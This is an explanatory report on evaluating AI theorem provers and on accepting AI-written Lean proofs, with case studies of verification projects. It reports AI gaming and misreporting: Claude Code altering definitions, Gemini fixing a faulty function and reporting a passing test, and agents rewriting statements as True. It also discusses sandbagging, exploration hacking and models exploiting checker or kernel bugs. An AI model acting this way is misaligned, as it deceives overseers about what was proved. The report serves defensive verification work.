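When AI systems solve well-known problems, the public seldom learns how many others they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Their benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considers important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

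Epoch AI reports results for five models on its benchmark in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and reports them separately.

| | Fixed-budget run | All attempts with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures settled | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
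| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | up to 6 |
| Total cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Cost per settled conjecture | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

Going from two conjectures to five cost roughly another $200,000, or about $67,000 for each additional one. Only the first column gives a score that can be compared with another model's result, because in the second the budgets and set-ups varied and some conjectures received more attempts than others.

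The larger budgets seem to have mattered more than the repeated attempts. Astra settled the two conjectures from the fixed-budget run every time it tried them, six times for one and four for the other, always for less than $300. Every success on the other three cost between $363 and $1,384, so a second run at $300 would probably have settled the same two. But larger budgets were not always enough. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all of them failed.

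The fixed-budget run also had a metering error. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed a third conjecture from the score because Astra had spent $405 on it, which was over the $300 limit. They couldn't correct for Astra having planned its work around the wrong balance. The total of $20,000 seems to count each failure at $300, and at the real prices the run must have cost over $35,000.

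In both the fixed-budget run and the extra attempts, a conjecture counted as settled only if Comparator, a strict proof checker from Lean's developers, accepted the proof. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public collection, and an AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI was still looking for Lean experts to check those 18 when it announced the results. No software checked the importance of the results or the accompanying explanations. For example, one conjecture concerns graphs that can be made bipartite by deleting a few edges, with the number limited by a slowly growing function. The checked theorem says that some function makes the conjecture false. Adamczewski and Bloom think the proof also shows how fast this function can grow, but software did not check that claim.

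Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. To place that release on an effort curve, one would need to know how many problems OpenAI tried and how much effort went into the failed attempts.

### Weak elicitation

A low score may come from a bad set-up and lead a tester to greatly underestimate the model. With a budget of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems in Requena and colleagues' basic loop and 69 in Moalla and colleagues' harness. Part of the difference had a trivial cause. The second harness imports all of Mathlib in advance, which prevents the invalid imports that spoiled many attempts in the basic loop.

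Lowering reasoning effort to save money can also backfire. At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 problems at $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each, because it needed far fewer attempts to compile a proof. Letting the model work longer before the harness summarised its work and cleared its context helped only up to a point. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 problems when this happened after every step, 72 when it happened every ten steps, and 60 when it happened every 200.

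Before concluding that a model can't prove something, testers should read a sample of the failures and separate the mathematical ones from those caused by the set-up, such as crashes, timeouts, invalid imports and refusals. They should then fix the set-up and run the test again. For the Erdős problem with 16 failures, for example, every attempt ended because Lean ran out of time, so the failures are little evidence of whether the model could find the argument.

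Testers who improve prompts and tools should do so on one set of problems and report results on another. Otherwise, some of the improvement may apply only to the problems they used to make the changes.

### Memorised problems and missing libraries

Models may have seen a benchmark's solutions during training, in which case the effort curve partly measures memory. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tests this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players build up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced the names of definitions and theorems with increasingly random characters, so a name such as `add_comm` might become a meaningless string. The logic stays the same, and the prompt contains all the definitions and earlier theorems, so a model that reasons from these should still be able to prove the next theorem.

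Li gave five models 68 theorems, with five tries at each of six levels of name scrambling. All five models took significantly longer when the names were scrambled, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer theorems. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop, which Li takes as evidence that they reason from the structure. The test was small enough that it could have missed a modest drop (a result like GPT-5's would arise by chance about 9% of the time if scrambling had no effect). The slowdown is also hard to interpret, because random strings are harder to read and copy even for a model that has memorised nothing. A model could also recognise the theorems from their form, since they are still those of ordinary arithmetic, although Li saw no model do so.

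His method is worth copying because it takes little work. The owner of the file checker could rename everything in her project and compare the effort curves for the original and renamed versions. If the renamed version costs more but reaches the same level, the familiar names mainly saved time. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) similarly pairs each miniF2F problem with an altered version and counts how often a model solves one but not the other.

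Newer problems offer better protection against memorisation. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, an opinion piece from a company that works on software verification, argues for keeping test problems secret, because public ones soon measure recall. Open problems have no published solution to memorise until somebody solves them. Epoch AI plans to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

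A high score may also reflect familiarity with Mathlib if a problem mainly requires knowing which lemma to use. Seed-Prover 1.5 made fewer and fewer library searches during training while its results improved, probably because it was memorizing the library. That knowledge is useful, but it won't help with a project's own definitions.

If the library lacks definitions or lemmas that a problem needs, a low score may be a poor measure of the model's reasoning. Of the FATE-X problems, 38% need definitions that Mathlib didn't have, and the model has to prove basic facts about them before it can start. Jiang and colleagues had experts grade the informal reasoning that came before the Lean code, and it was right much more often than the code. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because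 it had to prove a deep result that Mathlib lacked. If a project's library has such gaps, testers should measure informal proofs separately or supply the missing lemmas to every model.

### Models that hold back ability

Lean prevents a model from appearing better than it is at proving a fixed statement, but it can't show whether the model could have done better. A model may stop early without producing a proof because it judges the problem hopeless, because its training rewarded short answers, or, in principle, because it has some reason to look weak.

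The first of these seems to be common. On six open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues compared one-line prompts with detailed ones that explained the tools and told the model not to give up merely because a problem is open. A single attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with the short ones, so a tester using only the short prompts could have made six attempts and still underestimated the model.

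Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. One warning sign is an odd pattern of failures, such as proving hard lemmas about most programs but failing on easy ones about a program the model wrote itself. Testers can give the model part of the proof and see whether it completes the rest. They can also search the transcript for an argument the model found and then dropped.

Fine-tuning can also test whether a model already had an ability it wasn't showing. If a small amount of training on verified proofs greatly improves results on new problems, the model probably had most of the ability already, and the training changed how or whether it uses that ability. To check whether the training taught the skill instead, testers can give the same training to a model known to be weaker. If that model improves just as much, the training probably supplied the ability.

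Longer training makes it harder to tell whether a model gained a new ability or already had it. Seed-Prover 1.5 was trained for more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for proofs that Lean accepts, and its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The higher rate shows what the trained model can do, but not how much of that ability was already present in the original model.

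A model may have an ability even if fine-tuning brings no improvement. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model does at least occasionally, and before this training, Seed-Prover 1.5's developers removed problems that the model had never solved. Exploration hacking, which worries UK AISI, would therefore leave nothing to reward. Training on proofs from another source avoids this problem, but the model may then learn the proofs themselves. Outsiders also often can't fine-tune the strongest models.

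A successful test establishes only a minimum for what the model can do, and no number of failures establishes a maximum. This matters most when somebody uses failure as reassurance, for example to argue that a model can't find a flaw in the file checker.

### A reporting checklist

A report on an effort curve should allow a reader to repeat the test and to see what it leaves out. It should include:

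- the full list of tasks, when the testers chose it, and any tasks they removed afterwards;
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and the versions of Lean and Mathlib;
- the prompts, tools and harness, including whether the model can see its remaining budget;
- the one thing that varied, and everything else that changed along with it;
- successes at several budgets, with n, c and k for any pass@k figure;
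- the total cost including failures, the prices used, and the hours people spent on hints or repairs;
- extra attempts outside the fixed protocol, in a separate table;
- which program checked the proofs, who reviewed the statements, and an estimate of how many statements are wrong;
- a sample of failures sorted by cause, and which tasks the testers used to improve the set-up;
- the end date of the model's training data, and the date when each solution became public;
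- what the testers did to detect held-back ability, including any fine-tuning and the data they used for it.

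## Deciding whether to accept a finished proof

Suppose a model reports that it has proved the file checker correct. Its theorem reads `OnlyInsideWork allows`, and Lean shows a blue double check mark next to it. If a careful colleague had written the proof, the owner could stop checking there. But a model trained to get proofs accepted may have taken a shortcut that the check mark doesn't rule out.

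The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It advises treating unreviewed AI output as malicious. This applies even if the model has no bad intentions, since it may have tried many things until one of them made the errors go away.

### Freezing the statement and its definitions

One shortcut a model can take is to change what it has to prove. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns a system-safety mailing list about models that rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving the two equivalent. According to a funding proposal on Manifund, Claude Code has occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. When researchers asked an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting function, it corrected the function, ran the test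 on the corrected version and reported that the test passed.

The owner therefore keeps the approved text in a file that the model can read but not edit. For the file checker, this file contains `step`, `norm`, `OnlyInsideWork`, the code of `allows`, and the theorem without its proof:

```
theorem allows_correct : OnlyInsideWork allows := by sorry
```

The Manifund proposal would use this arrangement for theorems from AI safety research. A person would write the definitions, the statements and some lemmas that test the definitions, and AI systems would write most of the proofs.

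The owner should also freeze the build settings and the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a library update can change what the same text means. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark that supports two versions of Lean, tests that its statements compile in both but doesn't check whether they mean the same thing in each.

Freezing the file isn't enough, because the model can still write a second definition of `norm` in its own files and prove the theorem about that one.

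### Rebuilding from clean sources

Next, the owner rebuilds the project from the source files, without reusing anything the model compiled. This catches proofs that the model's last edit broke. *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines from the Lean community, also recommends checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem. Otherwise, the build can succeed without Lean ever checking the proof.

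Building a proof file carries its own risk because the file can define new tactics, which are programs that Lean runs during compilation. Without protection, such a program can do anything the user's account allows, including editing the approved statement. The build should therefore run in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read and change.

Comparator, a tool from the non-profit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO), does this automatically. Its documentation, *Comparator*, tells users not to compile the submitted file beforehand, because compiling it could tamper with the approved file. For the same reason, the owner shouldn't open the submission in an editor that runs Lean.

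### Comparing the statements

If the model had redefined `norm` to ignore "..", a faulty file checker that approves `/work/../etc/passwd` could have a valid proof. Comparing the text of the two theorems would not reveal the redefinition, because the theorem `OnlyInsideWork allows` would look the same.

Comparator exports both the approved project and the submission from Lean as data. It finds every definition that the approved statement uses, directly or through other definitions, and requires the submission to contain the same ones. SafeVerify, another tool for this job, compares the name, type and content of each approved definition with those of the submitted version.

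Both tools have trouble with definitions that the owner leaves open for the model to write. If she asks the model to write `allows` as well as the proof, Comparator will accept any function of the right type that makes the theorem provable. Under the first version of her specification, the model could submit a file checker that always answers "no". In an example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true or false. The solver must fill in an equivalent statement, which can be the Riemann hypothesis itself. A person or another program must therefore review every definition the model supplies. According to its documentation, *SafeVerify* also allows changes to any definition that depends on an open one, so if the owner leaves `step` open, the model can rewrite `norm` too.

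Sometimes nobody has checked that the formal theorem matches the claim people make about it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, points out that in many cases nobody had systematically tested this code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the post reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, so a reader who assumed it did would be at fault.

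A matching statement can still be the wrong one. For example, mathematicians disagree about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. The proof itself passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built.

### Listing axioms and rejecting unfinished parts

For a finished theorem, `#print axioms` should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These are `propext`, which makes equivalent statements equal, `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal once a definition groups them together, and `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any non-empty type. The owner should reject any proof whose list includes `sorryAx` or any other axiom she hasn't approved in advance.

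Even a proof that uses only standard axioms can be useless to someone who wants an algorithm, because `Classical.choice` lets a proof show that an object exists without providing a way to compute it. This doesn't affect the file checker, because `allows` is already a program.

Some proof assistants also have escape hatches, features that let a user skip a check and take responsibility for the result. In ACL2, a proof assistant based on the programming language Lisp, a user can declare a trust tag and then run code that ACL2 doesn't check, which can make ACL2 accept that 1 + 1 = 3.

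Lean's counterpart is native evaluation. Normally the kernel carries out every calculation in a proof. With native evaluation, Lean runs compiled code and the kernel accepts the answer, which is much faster. But this adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with every piece of fast code that replaces a slower definition. If the fast code gives a different answer from the definition, a false theorem can pass. The axiom list shows native evaluation as `Lean.trustCompiler`. lean4checker and Comparator can't recheck such proofs, so the owner should ask for one that doesn't use native evaluation.

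The axiom list can also be wrong. Rute (2025) argued on Lean's discussion forum that a checker for adversarial proofs shouldn't rely on `#print axioms`, because the command is part of the user interface and may have bugs. Comparator checks the axioms itself. Many research results rely on less strict tests. For MerLean-Prover, Li, Zhu and Ren required a clean build, an unchanged statement and an axiom list with only the standard axioms. These tests are reasonable for an honest author but wouldn't stop one determined to cheat.

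### Rechecking with another kernel

Code that runs during compilation can sometimes add a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked. *lean4checker* (leanprover, 2023) catches this by reading the compiled files and running every declaration through the kernel again. It assumes that those files have a valid format, and a skilled attacker could exploit that assumption. Comparator avoids this weakness by giving the kernel an exported copy of the proof where no code in the submission can reach it.

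Both tools can still fail if the kernel has a soundness bug, which lets it accept a false theorem. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), malicious code could exploit that bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator's users were safe.

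The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" contained no `sorry` and, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after that, according to their own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

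The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but that Kumar's proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda, which somebody else had recently reported. Comparator would have accepted the false proof as well. A second kernel therefore protects well against accidents, because two unrelated bugs are unlikely to affect the same honest proof, but it protects less well against an author who is looking for a bug in each kernel.

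Checking a proof with more kernels makes such an attack harder if the kernels were written separately. The Lean Kernel Arena compares more than a dozen, in languages including Rust, C#, Haskell and the typesetting language TeX. Some are not fully independent. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Carneiro's Lean4Lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

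Other proof assistants have soundness bugs. At the start of 2026, Agda's issue tracker listed 83 reports of proofs of a contradiction, 9 of them still open.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a user. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to show check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a fault in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

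People will look closely at a disproof of a famous conjecture or a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a false lemma about `norm` would probably attract no attention, so the owner can't count on somebody noticing it.

### Reading what remains of the trusted base

After these steps, the owner still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernels, Comparator, the sandbox, the operating system, and the hardware. Most of these are the same for every project, so many people have a reason to examine them. Her own statement and definitions don't get that attention, so she should reread them before accepting the proof.

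For a program, she also needs to know what code the machine will run. Lean lets a programmer attach a different implementation to a definition, usually to make it faster. The compiled program then uses the attached code, but the theorem is about the definition. SafeVerify's documentation warns that the tool doesn't check this and suggests searching the source for `implemented_by` and `extern` and banning them. The proof also doesn't cover bugs elsewhere in the system, such as in the code that opens the file after `allows` approves it.

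The table compares the main tools.

| Check | Suitable for | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | honest authors | errors and gaps in this theorem | gaps in imported files, added axioms |
| `#print axioms` | honest authors | also gaps anywhere in the proof, added axioms | theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | honest authors and simple cheating | theorems that bypassed the kernel | changed statements, malformed compiled files |
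| SafeVerify | adversarial authors, with a separate sandbox | changed statements and definitions, added axioms | attacks during compilation, replaced implementations, bad imports |
| Comparator | adversarial authors | also attacks during compilation | kernel bugs, escapes from the sandbox |
| Independent kernels, used with Comparator | adversarial authors | bugs in a single kernel | a proof that exploits every kernel used |

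The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator only for high-risk situations, such as competitions with large rewards. Reinforcement learning on accepted proofs creates a similar incentive to cheat, so anyone using a model trained this way should probably run Comparator by default.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude's help, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof is far too long for any person to check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

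They used four criteria from Buzzard's blog: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had reviewed. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof.

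In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) describes the checks he ran at MIT. He compared 8,700 compiled files from Mathlib and the libraries it depends on with the official copies, byte for byte, to rule out altered definitions. The exported proof is 62 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

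Sutherland's build used Lean 4.33.1, the version in Trail of Bits' demonstration, so a successful build alone would have been weak evidence. But the independent kernels read only the exported data. He ran his checks with Claude Code, although Claude had helped find the proof. That would be a concern if nobody else had checked it, but he published the exported proof and instructions for repeating the checks.

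Some checks gave no answer at first. Lean4Lean reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. An acceptance procedure should record such results separately from rejections, since they aren't evidence for or against the proof.

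Even here, the short statement depends on many other declarations. The file with the approved statements contains five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and exporting it produces 51,692 declarations. Nobody reread all of those in a day, so confidence in them comes mostly from Mathlib's years of use and review.

### Whether proof checking can withstand an adversary

Some researchers who work on verified AI-written code argue that interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust. They expect models to exploit anything the checker permits, such as an unsuitable axiom, a back door in the tactic language, or a soundness bug. They conclude that the harness designer must know the proof assistant well enough to recognise these exploits. They still think the approach is worth pursuing, with hardened checkers and better ways to obtain specifications.

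Others reply that proof assistants are much closer to robust than the alternatives for training AI systems. A human rater or another model can accept a wrong answer because it is persuasive, but a kernel follows exact rules, and if it accepts a false theorem, developers can find the bug and fix it. One defender of this view blamed Lean's weaknesses on its developers' lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. He also believed the kernel had no known holes, but that was no longer a safe assumption after July 2026.

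Comparator is further evidence that these weaknesses can be repaired. In October 2025, leanprover warned in the documentation for *Comparator* (2025) that nobody had independently tested how well the tool withstood malicious input. That December, Rute called it a beta version at best in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025). By November 2026, it was a built-in command in Lean 4.36. A malicious file could previously interfere with Lean directly, but an attacker now has to defeat the sandbox, the comparison or every kernel in use.

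Developers are also trying to rule out kernel bugs by proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing, but it isn't complete, because con-leche is written in Lean and its users must trust that Lean compiles it correctly.

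People still disagree, largely about whether developers can fix bugs faster than models find and exploit them. AI helped people find or exploit all three Lean faults from the summer of 2026. If a model finds such a bug during training, each false proof that passes earns a reward, and the model may learn to use the bug routinely before anyone notices. Developers can limit the damage by saving the exported proofs and rechecking them after each kernel bug fix.

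## What safety-related projects have obtained, and at what cost

In a real project, people first have to decide what to prove about a large body of code or theory, and somebody later relies on the result. Benchmarks involve neither, because the task is chosen in advance and ends when a checker accepts the answer. Several teams published accounts of real projects in 2026. Nearly all the figures are the teams' own, and a team whose project failed has little reason to write about it, so these cases probably make the work look easier than it usually is.

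### Signal's encryption code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Google DeepMind and Google used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code library that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. The team proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that later messages become secret again after the thief loses access. They also proved authentication and the secrecy of the handshake, in which two phones agree on their first shared key.

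The proofs are about the compiled program, meaning its 64-bit Arm instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They still rely on the team's Lean description of what each instruction does.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine code, so most of the proof text connects the protocol to the program that actually runs.

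The result is only as reliable as the experts' review of about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, one for every 250 lines of proof. That is a very good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read, and agents wrote the first version of the processor definitions.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team tested whether the specifications could catch real mistakes by putting two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program, a form of mutation testing. The agents proved that each version violated one of the security theorems. Two bugs are a small sample, but they show that the theorems aren't vacuous. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

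The proofs cover only a small command-line program that uses libsignal for two-person conversations. They leave out key generation, the rest of libsignal and the app itself. The proofs about messages assume that the underlying cryptography is hard to break and that the attacker has no quantum computer. Only the handshake's secrecy is proved against a future quantum computer, and that proof is symbolic, meaning it treats encryption as unbreakable without the key. ETV Bharat reported in a headline that the project had proved that WhatsApp's encryption works, which goes well beyond what the team proved.

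Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks, but Google hasn't disclosed what it cost. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped it up, so a team starting without such work would probably need longer. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software.

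### A price per line, and HighVoltage

Developers of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure, write new algorithms in Rust and verify them in Lean. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the specifications come from published cryptographic standards, so the main decisions about what the code should do were already written down.

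*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents generated about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. It estimates the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, though this varied a lot with the algorithm and the model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs. Only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines, and proofs shorter than 100 lines make up more than half of the total, so most of the work came in pieces that a model can handle in one conversation.

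At $3 a line, verifying 1,200 lines would cost $3,600. That figure presumably covers model usage but not the salaries of the people who prepared the specifications, prompts and advice for the agents.

HighVoltage has a target of about that size. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project, and Galois and Math, Inc. are carrying it out. The target is the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to a proof kernel). WireGuard creates private connections over public networks for users such as VPN services, private 5G networks and industrial control systems. The theorem would state that the C code follows the protocol's specification and never uses memory incorrectly.

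The two companies attempt the same proof with different tools. Galois uses VST, a mature system for verifying C programs in Rocq. Math, Inc. uses Lean, whose tools for C are newer, and expects to improve them during the project. If both succeed, their work will provide a rare comparison of two toolchains on the same deployed code.

As of late August 2026, Galois had announced no proof and still wrote that the project "will attempt" the verification. The cost of the SymCrypt work may be a poor guide to how hard this is. Rust already rules out many memory errors, whereas anyone verifying C code has to prove their absence, and the handshake code was not written with this kind of proof in mind.

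If the attempt fails, Galois has promised to document exactly where the tools, methods or models fell short. Such a document could be almost as useful as a proof, because outsiders learn little from the successful projects about what doesn't work.

### Moving a verified compiler to Lean

The compiler CompCert comes with a proof in Rocq, and Lean users can't import it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, describe how one expert and many parallel agents rebuilt its verified core in Lean in about six weeks. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested specifications for C programs.) The main theorem is roughly this:

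for every C program p and assembly program a: if the compiler turns p into a, and p never does anything undefined, then every behaviour of a is a behaviour that p allows.

This specification already existed, but the agents had to translate it, along with thousands of smaller theorems and definitions. The expert had them translate the definitions and statements first and postpone most of the proofs, so that many agents could work at once. Other agents then compared the translation with the Rocq original.

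The first of these audits found that 1,091 theorem statements had become the single word `True`, which has a one-word proof. The project had still compiled without errors. The finished project lists 4,908 theorems and similar obligations, all with proofs. If the agents had started the proofs without the audit, the final count might have looked just as good.

Later audits found subtler errors, and trying to write the proofs exposed two more. One was in a theorem about floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a whole number (the mantissa) times a power of two. The theorem states that a number in standard form fits the format if it is smaller than 2^emax, where emax is the format's largest exponent. The original theorem assumes that the precision is positive and smaller than emax. The translated statement didn't mention these assumptions explicitly, so Lean dropped them. The agents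 found a counterexample with precision 2 and emax = 1. The number 1, with mantissa 1 and exponent 0, is smaller than 2¹, but its exponent would have to be at most 1 − 2 = −1 to fit the format. The agents restored the assumptions and then proved the theorem.

The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens on the translation, most of them text reread from a cache. The true total is higher because about a quarter of the agents' 12,435 sessions have no usage records. About 59% of the recorded tokens went into review and repair. Some of that work may have achieved little, since the last problem whose repair affected large parts of the project turned up in the third of eleven broad rounds of review.

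The expert sent 1,071 messages and gave technical direction in only three. About 89% of them concerned workflow and coordination, such as starting a new session when the old one got too long. When automatic proving stopped with 471 theorems still unproved, he told agents which files to finish, and they found the arguments themselves. Wang and colleagues did not count the expert's hours, so his working time is unknown.

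Like the original's theorem, the port's doesn't cover the program that reads the C text or those that turn the assembly code into a file the machine can run. There is also no proof that the Lean version means the same as the Rocq version. Instead, Wang and colleagues compared the two compilers at an intermediate stage on more than 18,000 programs and found identical results every time.

They also tested whether agents can safely improve the compiler now that it is in Lean. GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours of working time in each system to make the compiled programs run faster without breaking the theorem. Compared with the original compiler, its Lean version cut the running time of 29 small programs by 11.7%, and its Rocq version cut it by 2.3%. This is weak evidence that Lean is better for this work, because each system had only one trial and the two starting compilers already differed. For oversight,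 it matters more that the agent could rewrite parts of a compiler and a machine could then check that the central guarantee still held.

### One person and five agents

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a project he ran alone with consumer subscriptions to Claude. In 37 days, he directed five long-running agents under a set of rules he calls the Salt method. The agents wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean about number theory. In the last week, they also produced a program that runs several tasks on one processor, a small verified compiler, and a processor design, which he submitted to a shared manufacturing run.

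Hickey never reads proofs. He describes what he wants in English, and the agents interview him about any gaps and contradictions they find. His answers become the requirements before any agent writes code. Later he receives a certificate, which restates the formal specification in simpler terms. Lean checks that the specification implies the certificate, so someone who reads only the certificate may miss part of what the agents proved but can't credit them with more than they proved. The reader still has to understand every definition the certificate uses.

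For the last five days or so, Hickey measured his own time. He was engaged for about 37 hours, or nearly eight hours a day, counting breaks of up to twenty minutes. He had first counted 44 hours, but an audit showed that the logs included one agent's instructions to the others as human input. About 43% of the updates to the mathematics, and 24% of those to the compiler and the processor, came during stretches of at least an hour without any input from him.

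He can't give a price per theorem because his subscription doesn't charge per request. He once calculated how much extra work verification adds, but a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52, and he withdrew the figure the same day. Similar ratios that other teams report from single runs deserve the same suspicion.

Hickey reports that no incorrect proofs entered the record. This mostly follows from using Lean, and it doesn't show that the statements were right. His error log is more informative. Over two weeks in July, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught roughly 250 errors, including overly broad claims, outdated citations and wrong types in statements. Two results he had believed were the first of their kind turned out not to be.

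The chip is only partly verified. In the version he submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from hardware descriptions generated by Lean code that had been checked. The other 614 came from code that agents had written in an ordinary hardware language. He relied on automatic solvers outside Lean for some of the links between design and circuit. The supplier expected to deliver the first physical chips in May 2027, so nobody had tested one.

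All these figures are Hickey's own. He is far from a typical user, because he built a proof system himself as a professor at Caltech. He doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

### Bugs at the edge of a proof

A partly verified program can still fail in the code its proof doesn't cover. AI agents wrote the correctness proof for lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026), the notes to a security podcast, reports that somebody used Claude to fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found two bugs, both outside the verified code.

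This second-hand account supports the proof, since that many runs would probably have exposed a common fault in the verified part. But a fuzzer usually detects crashes and memory errors, and can miss wrong output that causes neither. The notes' description of lean-zip as verified "end to end" is also too broad, because people who use it also run the unverified code, which an attacker can choose to target. Any project that verifies a component should also fuzz the finished program, starting with the code that passes data into the verified part.

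Trying to write a proof can also reveal bugs in unverified code. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that frontier models often missed bugs in software for the Monad blockchain when asked for an ordinary code review. The models found these bugs when asked to construct Rocq proofs about the same code.

A plausible reason for this is that a proof has to cover every case, including the one where a number is too large or a list is empty, while a reviewer can move on once a function looks sensible. The agents that worked on CLEVER noticed their own faulty step counters in the same way. However, Category Labs gives no counts or costs, and a proof attempt probably takes the model much longer than a review. Testing whether the advantage comes from the proof or the extra time would require giving an ordinary review the same budget.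 If the advantage holds up, proof attempts would be worthwhile even when they fail.

### Formalizing AI safety theory

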